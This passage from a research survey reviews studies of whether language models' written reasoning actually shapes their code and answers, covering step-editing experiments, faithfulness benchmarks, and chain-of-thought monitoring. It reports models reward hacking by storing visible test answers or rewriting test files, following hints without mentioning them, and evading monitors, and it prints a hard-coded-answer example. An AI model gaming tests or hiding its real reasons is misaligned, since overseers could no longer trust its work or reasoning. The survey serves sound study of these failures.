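Freezing measures only a step's direct effect on the answer. If the last line of a calculation reads "so she earns 18 dollars", the model can copy 18 whatever happened earlier, so an important early step can score near zero. Regenerating also includes the step's effect through later steps, so it usually gives a higher score. Mistral-7B on SVAMP is an exception, possibly because regenerating gave the model a chance to recover from the odd step, while freezing left it with text that contradicted itself.

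Removing steps tests whether the earlier ones were enough. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step, cut everything after it, and measured how much of the model's confidence margin for the right answer disappeared. On artificial logic problems, the loss was 84% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 21% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Gemma-2-9B became more confident after the corruption. Ye and colleagues point out that a small loss may mean either that the model does not rely on the step or that the earlier steps were already sufficient.

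Results from regeneration can be ambiguous too. Khanzadeh reversed the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o. In one case, the agent had to start from a denial of human-caused global warming but still reached almost the same final answer. Khanzadeh treats such cases as "Reasoning Theater", but also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. In those cases, the later text may well have shaped the answer. The size of the effect is uncertain because Khanzadeh gives the sample as 500 questions in one place and 30 traces in another.

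A high score isn't always desirable. When Swaroop and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to depend more on its steps, its score on GSM8K rose to 3.14, but it solved only 39% of the problems. When they also trained it on correct answers, it scored 1.33 and solved 87%.

### Editing a step in the two-number problem

Take the numbers [3, 2, 4] and the target 6, and suppose the model has written these steps:

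1. Keep a dictionary from each number to its index.
2. For each number, look up its partner.
3. Store the value after the lookup.
4. On [3, 2, 4] this returns [1, 2], which is correct.

Now change "after the lookup" to "before the lookup" in step 3. A program that obeys the edit looks like this:

```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
    seen = {}
    for i, x in enumerate(nums):
        seen[x] = i
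        if target - x in seen:
            return [seen[target - x], i]
```

A program that follows the edit pairs the first 3 with itself and returns [0, 0], as the first draft in the invented reasoning trace does, while one that ignores the edit returns [1, 2].

If step 4 is left unchanged, it contradicts the flawed step 3, and a program that returns [1, 2] may be following step 4. If the model writes step 4 again, it may work through the example, get [0, 0], identify the result as wrong and restore the order. The program is then correct because of the reasoning, unlike in a silent correction, where the model writes correct code without acknowledging the flaw. The clearest test of step 3 alone is to remove step 4 and ask for the code immediately after step 3.

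One program isn't enough, because a model sometimes makes this mistake without any help. The effect of the edit is

P([0, 0] | do(before)) − P([0, 0] | do(after)).

If 140 of 200 programs return [0, 0] with the edited step and 3 of 200 do so with the original, the effect is 70% − 1.5% = 68.5 percentage points.

### Predicting the answer in advance

We know before the test what a program that implements the edited plan will return. Without such a target, any change in the output would count as influence, even a crash. But a program that crashes after the edit hasn't implemented the new step, and the edit may just have confused the model.

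Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built a test of this kind from chains of made-up facts. To answer a question, the model had to look up two to six facts in turn, stating each result. For each step, the researchers knew which final answer would follow if that step had a different result. They changed the step in two ways, by editing its text and by activation patching. Activation patching leaves the text alone and replaces the activations (the numbers the model computes at each token) with those from a run in which the step had a different result.

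| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Answers that changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Editing the text of the step | 88.2% |
| Patching activations at the step | 76.9% |
| Patching activations at the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patching activations at a random position | 11.3% |

On matched items, text editing changed the answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did, with 111 answers changing only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch. The gap was 20 points on two-step problems and 7 on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps. However, some of the gap probably comes from the limits of patching. Even patching the underlying fact changed fewer answers than editing the text. The patch also affects only one layer, so information from the original step can still reach later tokens through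 the layers below it.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less often, especially on long problems. Patching produced the predicted answer in 68% of cases with two steps and 30% with six. These results cover only the 120 of 250 problems that the model had answered correctly in the required format.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran a known-target test closer to programming. A model read a short Python function with an input, wrote a step-by-step trace of its variables' values, and predicted the output. The researchers then changed a value in the correct traces and corrected the wrong ones. For example, if a function doubles 3 and adds 1, changing the 6 in the trace to 8 should change the predicted output from 7 to 9.

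With thinking mode off, Qwen3-235B gave an output that matched its own trace in 74% of cases. After the trace was edited, its output matched the new trace in only 17%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate fell from 60% to 47%. A match between steps and output can therefore be very weak evidence that the model used the steps. The strongest models could often work out the output from the function, which was still in the prompt and conflicted with the edited trace. Trusting the function over a trace with an error is sensible, and the standard prompt didn't mention that the trace might have been edited. Still, telling Qwen3-8B to trust the trace in a conflict didn't make it any more consistent on this task.

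Somov and colleagues also let models pass the trace to a tool that calculated the result. The difference between results before and after editing then mostly fell below 3 points across their four kinds of task. They attribute much of the original difference to trouble with the calculation, though they think the larger models bypassed the trace on the Python task. Using the tool doesn't separate these explanations, because it both does the calculation for the model and prevents the model from bypassing the trace.

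### Edits that the model wouldn't write

A handwritten edit to a model's reasoning may have little effect because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences into the reasoning that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand, by other models or by the same model in other contexts all had effects close to zero. The effects were much larger when the researchers let the model continue from the same point many times and picked a continuation with the desired meaning. In some cases, this stopped the behaviour completely.

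An edit that leaves the output unchanged doesn't prove that the step had no influence. Sampling the replacement from the model largely solves this problem, but it takes a lot of compute and works only if the model sometimes writes the step the researchers need. A strong model may never write "store before the lookup" on such an easy problem. Ye and colleagues used a check that takes less compute, keeping an edit only if it changed the length by at most two tokens and the new text was not much less probable under the model than the old.

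Odd edits can also make a step seem more influential than it is. Swaroop and colleagues excluded edits with scores above 8 from their training data because the resulting text was usually incoherent. If the model's confidence drops after incoherent text, that is weak evidence that the original step mattered. It helps to predict which answer an edit should produce, because incoherent text will rarely lead the model to exactly that answer.

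### Steps that come back

Removing a step may not change the output because the model restates it soon afterward. Macar and colleagues therefore removed a sentence, let the model continue, and repeated this whenever a similar sentence reappeared. They compared the final outcomes only after the content was gone from the whole reasoning trace.

In the blackmail scenario, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important after a single removal, but after repeated removal, sentences that set out a plan had clearly larger effects than others. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts and made almost no difference.

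Reasoning about code is repetitive. For example, the order of lookup and storage may appear in the plan, in a worked example and in a draft of the program. Changing the order in one place only tests whether that sentence affects the output, so testing the effect of the idea requires changing it everywhere. Some of the repetition can't be removed without changing the problem. If the task gives [1, 2] as the expected output for [3, 2, 4], the model can recover the right order from that example.

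### Scoring only correct answers

Researchers often test only the attempts that the model got right, as Ye and colleagues and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did. This keeps general failure from looking like a failure to follow the steps, but it can bias the result. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the size of the bias. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and A be 1 if the model responds properly to the edit. The rate among correct attempts is E[AC] / E[C], and the rate among all attempts is E[A]. Subtracting gives

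bias = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The bias is zero if solving a problem and following an edit are uncorrelated, and positive if the model tends to follow edits more often on problems it can solve. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% correctly. It responded properly to 50.7% of all edits but to 58.1% of those on problems it had solved, a bias of 7.4 points. The bias was 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 2.4 and 1.6 points for two other models, which could be due to chance. Part of the bias arose because the models solved problems with fewer operations more often, and edits to those problems were also easier to follow.

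Pan and Pan presented each edited problem as a new task, so they weren't editing the model's own trace. The formula holds either way, but the bias could be larger or smaller for edited traces. With code, it could be negative. If a model writes a flawed plan and follows it, the program fails and drops out of the sample, but if the model ignores the plan, the program may pass and stay in. Keeping only correct programs would then make plans look less influential than they are.

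They advise scoring every attempt when the right response to the edit is known. When it isn't, as with most questions in ordinary language, researchers should at least state which attempts they counted.

### Influence without a full account

Even a perfect intervention shows only that the text affected the output. The plan in the earlier example influenced the code, but it was still misleading because it never mentioned the manager who likes sorting.

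Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a few sentences can't describe everything a large network computes, so an explanation that omits something may be incomplete without being false. They took reasoning that a test had labelled unfaithful because it didn't mention a hint in the prompt, and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had influenced those answers despite the omission. Checking whether reasoning mentions an influence therefore can't replace testing whether the reasoning affects the answer. Leaving out the manager's remark is still a flaw, because a reader would want to know about it.

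The stated steps can be true even if they don't influence the output, as the earlier example of the memorised program showed. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that, without independent knowledge of how a model reached its answer, each test can only rule out particular ways the steps might be unfaithful.

### Why programs are harder to score

With a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability of each letter before and after an edit. A program has hundreds of tokens and can be written in many ways that behave the same. If an edit to the plan renames the dictionary from `seen` to `positions`, the probability of the original program falls sharply, so the log-probability formula would rate the edit as very influential even though the program's behaviour stays the same. Swapping two lines changes little of the text but can break the program.

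For answers longer than one token, Ye and colleagues used the probability of the first token as a stand-in for that of the whole answer. This can work when the answer is a number, but both versions of the two-number program start with the same three lines, so the first token's probability would show no effect.

Running the programs is better, but the inputs have to be right. The two versions can give different results only when the loop reaches a number that is exactly half the target. On [2, 7, 11] with target 9, both return [0, 1], and a test suite made of such cases would suggest that the edit had no effect. Even a well-chosen input can mislead. A model could store the value first, as the edited step requires, and add a safeguard:

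```python
        seen[x] = i
        if target - x in seen and seen[target - x] != i:
```

This returns [1, 2] on [3, 2, 4], the same output as a program that doesn't follow the edit. The difference shows only when one reads the code or tries [3, 3] with target 6, where the second 3 overwrites the first and the function returns nothing.

Overall pass rates are even less informative about whether the reasoning shaped the code. In *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, six model configurations wrote database queries and data analysis code for 304 questions. The researchers compared ordinary reasoning with three substitutes: unrelated filler, scrambled words and reasoning for a different question. Accuracy changed by −0.36, +0.16 and −0.49 points, none of them a detectable difference. The average would stay the same if the content of the reasoning had no influence, but also if a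 substitute broke some programs and repaired as many others, or if it led to different programs that gave the same results.

When researchers directly compare programs written from the original and edited reasoning, any difference may be due to chance, because a model often writes different programs for the same prompt. They need to generate several programs from the unedited reasoning to see how much those vary. An edit has a measurable influence only if it changes the programs by more than that.

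## Does generated code follow the reasoning written before it?

Code often departs from the reasoning written before it, and sometimes this makes the code better. When researchers planted a mistake at the start of the reasoning, twelve open models carried it consistently through to the program in only about a quarter of eligible cases. In many of the other cases, the program still passed its tests. Even without planted mistakes, small models often generated reasoning that included safety checks that seemed to be missing from their code.

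### Planting a mistake in the trace

For *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) assembled 7,186 problems in seven areas, including 861 coding tasks. Of the coding tasks, 638 came from LiveCodeBench and 223 from DS-1000, a set of data science questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning for each problem, stopping short of the finished code. GPT-5 then screened the results and removed more than a third of the coding items.

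The researchers prefilled the flawed text at the start of the model's reasoning trace. They also ran each model without the planted text.

The next step was to label the stance of each part of the output. For code, the main stances are "correct" and "incorrect". o3 judged the reasoning and any explanation after it, while public tests determined the stance of the program. A case counts as faithful if it meets two conditions:

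- **Consistency:** each part of the output has the same stance as the part before it, or explicitly identifies the mistake it departs from. This must hold both with and without the planted text.
- **Causal influence:** the planted text changes the stance of the model's own reasoning or of its final answer.

Write S for the stance, r and a for the reasoning and answer in the ordinary run, and r_new and a′ for what the model writes after the planted text. Causal influence then means that

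S(r_new) ≠ S(r) or S(a′) ≠ S(a).

Han and colleagues scored only cases in which the planted reasoning had a different stance from the model's own. The planted reasoning is meant to be wrong, so an eligible coding case is normally one where the model had reasoned correctly by itself. These are the results over all twelve models:

| Task | Eligible cases | Faithful, of those eligible |
|---|---|---|
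| Legal questions | 75% | 70.17% |
| Logic | 74% | 58.28% |
| Reviewing papers | 47% | 58.03% |
| Claims about tables | 75% | 57.92% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 91% | 51.66% |
| Mathematics | 87% | 28.06% |
| Code | 63% | 24.18% |
| All tasks | 73% | 50.27% |

The models' scores on code ranged from 12.3% for Magistral-Small to 38.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

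### Why correcting a mistake lowers the score

Suppose a model solves the two-number problem correctly by itself, and the planted text then tells it to store each number before looking up its partner. It could respond in four ways:

| What the model does | Program | Result under the two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the mistake and builds it into the program | Fails | Faithful |
| Points out the mistake in its trace and restores the right order | Passes | Unfaithful: no causal influence |
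| Restores the right order in its trace without comment | Passes | Unfaithful: inconsistent, and no causal influence |
| Accepts the mistake in its trace but writes the right order in the program | Passes | Unfaithful: inconsistent |

The second result is odd, because the consistency condition explicitly allows open corrections. But the model's reasoning and program end up with the same stances as in the ordinary run, so the formula finds no influence. A model that was right to begin with can therefore count as faithful almost only by writing a program that fails. (It could also accept the mistake in its trace and openly correct it in the explanation afterwards.)

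The third and fourth rows are both silent corrections, but the program contradicts the model's own final reasoning only in the fourth. In the third, it follows the reasoning that the model wrote after the planted text.

A lack of causal influence accounts for 51.4% of the unfaithful coding cases, or about 39% of all eligible coding cases. Another 29.2% of the unfaithful cases were inconsistencies after the planted text, and 12.7% were inconsistencies in the ordinary run. On the five tasks other than code and mathematics, most unfaithful cases were inconsistencies after the planted text.

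The paper describes the first group as cases where the reasoning may change without the answer following. Under its formula, however, a change in the reasoning alone counts as causal influence. The breakdown also doesn't separate open corrections from silent ones. A silent correction within the trace breaks both conditions, and the paper doesn't explain which group it belongs to.

When a coding output became inconsistent after the planted text, 39% of the breaks came where the model took over from that text, 33% between the trace and the explanation, 20% between the explanation and the program, and 8% directly between the trace and the program. The later breaks matter more to someone who reads a trace to understand a program, because the model departed from reasoning it had written itself.

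In 22% of the coding cases that did show causal influence, the stance of the reasoning changed but the test result did not, the highest share of any task. In some of these cases, the program probably passed even though the trace had accepted the mistake, as in the fourth row.

### Recovery or reasoning without effect?

Output lengths suggest that when planted text fails to influence code, it is often because the model checks it. After the planted text, Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 7,453 tokens on coding tasks, compared with 8,845 in an ordinary run. On logic problems it wrote only 47, down from 1,608. Its faithfulness score was 24.7% on code and 88.6% on logic. This measure gives a higher score to a model that accepts a flawed argument and answers at once than to one that works through the problem again.

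This may also explain why corrupted comments so easily misled the weaker models in the earlier experiment. Those models went straight from the comments to the program, with little opportunity to correct the errors.

Some planted mistakes may have had no effect because the flawed reasoning wasn't believable or didn't lead to a specific wrong answer. Two reviewers independently checked ten coding items against both criteria. They approved the reasoning in 13 of their 20 judgments and disagreed about five of the ten items. The public tests are also weak. For contest problems, they are usually just the few examples in the task description, so a program could contain the planted mistake and still pass them.

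The tests can also create inconsistencies that are not caused by unfaithful reasoning. If a model reasons soundly but leaves out a library import, its reasoning is "correct" and its program "incorrect". This mismatch counts against the model in the same way as a program that ignores the plan.

For these reasons, the 24.18% is closer to a measure of how often models follow a bad plan than of how often reasoning shapes code. In many of the other cases, the model's later steps may have corrected the mistake. A better test of influence would be to plant a different but equally correct approach, such as sorting the numbers while keeping track of their original positions. The model would then have no mistake to correct, and the program would show which approach the model had used.

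### What reinforcement learning changed

Han and colleagues also compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models that had gone through different training. The scores cover all seven tasks together:

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.32% | 50.93% |

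Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the scores by 13.7 and 10.5 points. The researchers suggest that this is because the rewards, like those used for DeepSeek-R1, depend mainly on the format and the final answer.

However, reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo's score, so it doesn't always have this effect. The drop may not occur on coding tasks either. On these tasks, MiMo scored 20.8% with reinforcement learning alone and 21.2% when it was fine-tuned first, although the two versions' overall scores differ by 12 points. The paper doesn't report separate coding scores for the base and fine-tuned versions.

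The lower overall score may reflect better recovery from mistakes. In the MiMo version with both kinds of training, the planted text had no causal influence in about 37% of eligible cases, compared with 16% for the version with reinforcement learning alone. But the outputs became inconsistent after the planted text in only about 15% of cases, compared with 22%. The version that scored lower was thus more coherent and more often returned to its original stance. Both versions had reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't show how reinforcement learning changed the fine-tuned model.

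### Checks that never reach the code

Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, compared models' own reasoning with their own code, rather than planting reasoning the models might never have written. They tested four open code models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 166 sections of requirements documents for products such as a password manager and a web store. For each section, the model planned up to five C++ functions, then for each function wrote three to six reasoning steps and the code.

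Each model did this once with a general prompt ("Write C++ code") and once with a prompt that asked for secure code, input validation and memory safety. A simple text search then recorded whether the reasoning mentioned a check, such as validating an input, and whether the function contained one. These are the shares of functions with a recognised check:

| Prompt | Reasoning mentions a check | Reasoning doesn't mention one |
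|---|---|---|
| General | 33.5% | 12.9% |
| Security | 49.9% | 16.7% |

So a mention makes a check in the code much more likely, but even with the security prompt, the check appears only about half the time. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B had to write a function that validates the HTML of a website. Its reasoning described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries for both. But the function contained only comments and `return true`, so it would accept any page.

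The security prompt changed the reasoning more than the code. Steps about validation, memory, threats or prevention rose from 7.1% to 18.1% of all steps, while steps that referred to specific code fell from 46.5% to 38.2%. With either prompt, about 28% of the functions were stubs, with an empty body, a placeholder or only trivial statements. The rise in security-related steps was also not detectably greater for requirements that concerned security than for those that didn't. The models may simply have written in a more cautious tone because the prompt asked for caution.

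This study shows only an association between the reasoning and the code, because nobody changed the reasoning. Both are likely to include a check when a function reads a user's input, and to leave it out when a function adds two prices. The task could therefore produce much of the difference between the columns, even if the reasoning had no effect on the code.

The security prompt also seems to have done more than increase the share of functions whose reasoning mentioned a check. That share rose from 49% to 68%. At the check rates in the table's first row, this increase alone would have raised the share of functions containing a check from 22.9% to about 27%, but it rose to 39.2%. The prompt may have affected the code directly, or the mentions within a function may have become more frequent or more specific, which a yes-or-no measure can't detect.

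The measure is also coarse in other ways. Reasoning counts as mentioning a check if it contains any of several terms such as "verify", "ensure" or "empty". Code counts as containing one if it has, for example, a size comparison, a test for an empty value or a call to `find()`. The two don't have to be the same check, so reasoning about the length of a password would match code that tests whether a list is empty. The search could also miss checks that a function leaves to another function. Mahmud and colleagues did not verify this measure by hand. They dropped "ensure" from a related word list as too generic when two annotators reviewed that list, but kept the word in this measure.

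These models are also very weak by current standards. None produced files that compiled for more than 22% of the sections. A model that can't write validation code may still describe validation in its explanation, and a larger model might implement what it describes much more often.

### Wrong steps behind working programs

Human review can be a more careful way to judge whether a step is wrong than a text search. In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning and code from DeepSeek-R1, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The tasks were 230 Python functions from open-source projects, drawn from the CoderEval benchmark, and 111 feature requests from SWE-bench. Experienced programmers and students judged the reasoning behind the 1,023 resulting programs.

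| | Reasoning judged correct | Reasoning judged flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Program passed | 185 | 25 |
| Program failed | 56 | 757 |

The reasoning behind 25 of the 210 passing programs (11.9%) contained errors. Eighteen of these programs came from Gemini, seven from o1 and none from DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models used other knowledge to avoid their own mistakes. If so, these were silent corrections that occurred without any planted text. Alternatively, the tests may not have covered the part of the program that the mistake affected.

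Of the 241 correct chains of reasoning, 56 (23%) led to programs that failed, although the paper's abstract gives 18.5%. Most of these failures (44) came from the SWE-bench requests, where new code has to fit into a large existing project and many details can still go wrong even when the plan is sound.

The strong overall match between flawed reasoning and failing programs is less informative than it looks, because the annotators could see the error messages and a reference solution when they examined failed programs, which makes it easier to find fault with the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, they judged the reasoning correct for all 70 programs that passed and flawed for all 160 that failed. This perfect match suggests that the test results influenced their judgments.

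Code can also follow flawed reasoning exactly. The researchers traced 53.6% of the flaws to task descriptions that were unclear or left out something the model needed. One task was to check whether a particular module was available, but the description didn't name it. The code did what the flawed reasoning described, but the program failed because the model had used a placeholder name for the module.

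Telling a model what was wrong with its reasoning rarely led to working code. The researchers tried this on failures that the annotators blamed on the model rather than the task description, and had each model try again. Even with a detailed description of the error, the pass rate was at most 7.4% on CoderEval and 2.8% on the SWE-bench requests. The models may have corrected the steps badly, or the code may also have had errors that didn't come from the steps.

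Some errors in a trace concern what a program does when it runs, rather than how to write it. *ReMind* (2025) had five models reason through the execution of their own correct HumanEval programs. None was right every time, and the weakest was right for only 55.3% of its programs. A model can therefore make a mistake while checking an example in its trace and still have a working program. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) located the statement at which a model's account of a program's execution first went wrong. But it examined only traces that ended in a wrong output, so it doesn't show how often a model makes a mistake along the way and still reaches the right output.

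### Steps that leave something out

Reasoning about code is more often incomplete than illogical. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) asked six models with thinking modes to solve 100 BigCodeBench tasks and set out their reasoning in numbered steps. Twenty-one graduate students rated the results, three for each task. They found gaps in 44.5% of the 600 chains of reasoning, unnecessary steps in 33.5%, and faulty logic in 7.5%. The most common gap was failing to consider edge cases, such as missing files or invalid values.

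The raters judged steps that the models wrote on request, which may differ from their raw reasoning traces. They checked these steps against the task, not the program. Even the study's "claim-implementation mismatch" category refers to a claim that conflicts with a later step of the reasoning. In the printed example, the plan calls for vertical lines to mark values on a chart, but the lines should be horizontal. The error is in the plan, so a program that drew vertical lines would be following it.

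Incomplete reasoning was only weakly related to failing code. The rank correlation between completeness and failure was −0.22 on the 14 hardest tasks and −0.10 on the other 86, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that more complete reasoning always goes with less failure. One reason may be that completeness varied little, since four of the six models had average scores above 0.95 out of 1. Another may be that a program can handle an edge case that the steps never mention. The small models' C++ functions also sometimes included checks that their steps didn't mention.

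Xue and colleagues also asked a model for fewer reasoning steps on tasks it had solved. In one task, the model had to read a JSON file, write its output to a new file and return that file's location. When the researchers cut the reasoning from seven steps to four, it no longer covered any of these actions, and the program failed. This suggests that the code depended on the missing steps.

On the easier tasks, the stronger models often still succeeded with 10% to 30% fewer steps. On the hard ones, cutting 10% of the steps made most models fail, but each model had originally solved only two to five of those tasks. The paper doesn't describe rerunning the solved tasks with the full number of steps, so some of the programs might have failed the second time even with every step included.

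## Does the reasoning mention the shortcuts a model takes to pass tests?

The reasoning often doesn't mention these shortcuts. When small models learned to pass tests by storing the expected answers, their reasoning almost never mentioned it. Shortcuts that take several steps to work out are mentioned more often, although most of the evidence for this comes from mathematics and science questions rather than code.

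### Stored answers

Suppose a model has to solve the two-number problem and its prompt includes two of the tests. It could write this:

```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
    if nums == [3, 2, 4] and target == 6:
        return [1, 2]
    if nums == [2, 7, 11] and target == 9:
        return [0, 1]
```

The function passes both visible tests and fails any hidden test with other numbers. The reasoning before it might accurately discuss empty lists and repeated numbers, yet leave out that the expected answers in the prompt shaped the program.

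Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as reward hacking if the model passes the tests without solving the original problem. In the paper's experiments, one model learned to rewrite the test file so that it always reported success, and another changed the target number to one it could reach.

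These shortcuts don't always work. *X-Coder* (2026) inspected 700 attempts at LiveCodeBench problems by a model trained with reinforcement learning and found shortcuts in 60 programs, 56 of which contained stored sample answers. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general algorithm.

Anyone who reads the function above can see the stored answers, so they don't need the reasoning to catch this shortcut. The reasoning matters more when the final answer looks normal.

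### A code repair experiment

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained Gemma3-4B to repair faulty solutions to programming contest problems. The prompt contained the faulty code, some visible tests, and an instruction not to store test inputs in a lookup table. The reward depended on passing those tests.

The pass rate on visible tests soon approached 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Lookup tables became more common over the same period. They may not explain the whole gap, since a genuine but poor repair can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

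The researchers then searched the reasoning behind each lookup-table solution for lookup code. They almost never found any when the model had been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. One task was to check whether a small grid appears inside a larger one. The model's reasoning repeatedly mentioned unhandled edge cases and included a plan to slide a window across the larger grid, but its program compared the input with the stored test cases.

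Jia and colleagues describe this as a problem of information flow. Let P be the prompt, C the reasoning and A the answer, which here is the program. They call the reasoning complete if

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0,

meaning that once we know the reasoning, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer. The grid example fails this condition because the stored answers went from the prompt to the program without appearing in the reasoning.

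They tested four ways to weaken this direct route. Each changes only the calculation that updates the model's weights, so the model still writes outputs and receives rewards as usual.

| Training method | Change to the weight update | Lookup code in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | None | Almost never |
| Update mask | The tokens of the program can't draw on the prompt through attention | Much more often |
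| Gradient mask | They can, but the learning signal doesn't pass back through those attention links | Almost never |
| CoT gradient | Only positions in the reasoning contribute directly to the weight changes | Much more often, and most consistently |
| FACT | The update distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt in a harmful direction, and the model learns to cope with the distortion | Much more often |

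A language model that judged the reasoning gave similar results. With CoT gradient, it found the shortcut mentioned in nearly all the reasoning traces for hacked programs. The methods ranked the same way on the larger Gemma3-12B. None of the methods stopped the model from using lookup tables.

The reasoning can also contain a shortcut without identifying it as one. The three printed traces, from update mask, CoT gradient and FACT, all describe the lookup table as a "corrected version" of the code. Each contains a draft of the program, which the final program repeats. The completeness condition may encourage such drafts, because a program needs many details from the prompt, such as the input format, and a full draft is an easy way to include them all.

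A test on mathematics is therefore more informative, because a reader can't tell from a numerical answer alone how the model reached it. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints during testing. With ordinary training, the reasoning acknowledged the hints less often as training went on. With CoT gradient, about 90% of the responses that followed a hint acknowledged it at least implicitly. The two models followed the wrong hints about equally often.

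### Hints planted in questions

Hints make it easier to measure what a model's reasoning omits, because researchers can add or remove a hint and see whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used hints in multiple-choice questions and trained models with a faulty reward that encouraged them to follow the hints.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used that training design on Llama 3.1 8B in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, an answer left in the question's metadata, and a made-up function for checking answers. The function looks like code, but the model still only had to choose a letter. In training, 90% of the questions had a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for choosing that answer.

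After training, the model followed the hints more than 99% of the time. Among the answers that a hint had influenced, the share that mentioned the hint rose only from 8% to 11%, so the model followed a hint without mentioning it in 88% of all responses.

Other models mention hints much more often. Jia and colleagues looked at hard science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did so in 54.3%.

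Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to programming in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, which used questions that test whether a model understands and can trace code. They put the correct answer at the start of the prompt as a hint, without comment, and trained two small Qwen models until the models learned to exploit it. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. GPT-4o then tried to identify the shortcuts from the models' reasoning.

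GPT-4o's F1 scores as a monitor were 0.384 and 0.215 for the two models. F1 combines the share of shortcuts that a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct, with a maximum of 1. If half the traces involved shortcuts, flagging every trace would score 0.67. GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.627 and 0.586, when the models had no such training and the prompt openly attributed the answer to a professor. GPT-4o is an old model, so a stronger one might detect more shortcuts in the same traces.

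### Shortcuts that take work

A model can copy an answer from the prompt without any written reasoning. If it has to decode the answer first, it may need to write out some of the decoding.

The nonprofit evaluator METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models mathematics questions they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. One clue, a note about a code change, gave the answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002. Since the models couldn't solve the questions on their own, a correct answer meant they had used the clue.

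In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked the clue out. But this standard is lenient, because a trace can pass by showing the calculation without mentioning the clue. When METR required a mention, models often failed, even with complex clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

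OpenAI's o3 then tried to detect clue use from the question, the reasoning and the answer, without seeing the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clues were simple enough to use without reasoning. However, these questions were beyond the models' ability, so a correct answer without a valid derivation would stand out. A shortcut could be harder to spot in a program the model could write properly.

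*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested 11 recent models on science questions with simple and complex hints, all of which pointed to wrong answers. A complex hint might require the model to turn two letters into numbers, add them and find the remainder after dividing by four. With simple hints, the models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points.

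Models may have ignored some complex hints because they couldn't decode them or didn't try, so the smaller increase doesn't by itself show that they were more open about using them. Dhoot also measured whether each model could decode a hint without written reasoning, and some could, even when the hint involved multiplying large numbers. But for every combination of model and hint, less than 30% of followed hints went unmentioned, and this share had little relation to whether the model needed written reasoning to decode the hint. Models often wrote out the decoding when they didn't need to, so they do this partly out of habit and not only because decoding is difficult.

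### Hard problems with easy shortcuts

A model may need to reason at length to solve a problem and still not mention something that influenced its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues showed this with a difficult medical diagnosis task in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning, and compared its answers with and without one fact about the patient.

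If p₁ is the chance of the right diagnosis with the fact and p₀ the chance without it, the fact influenced at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

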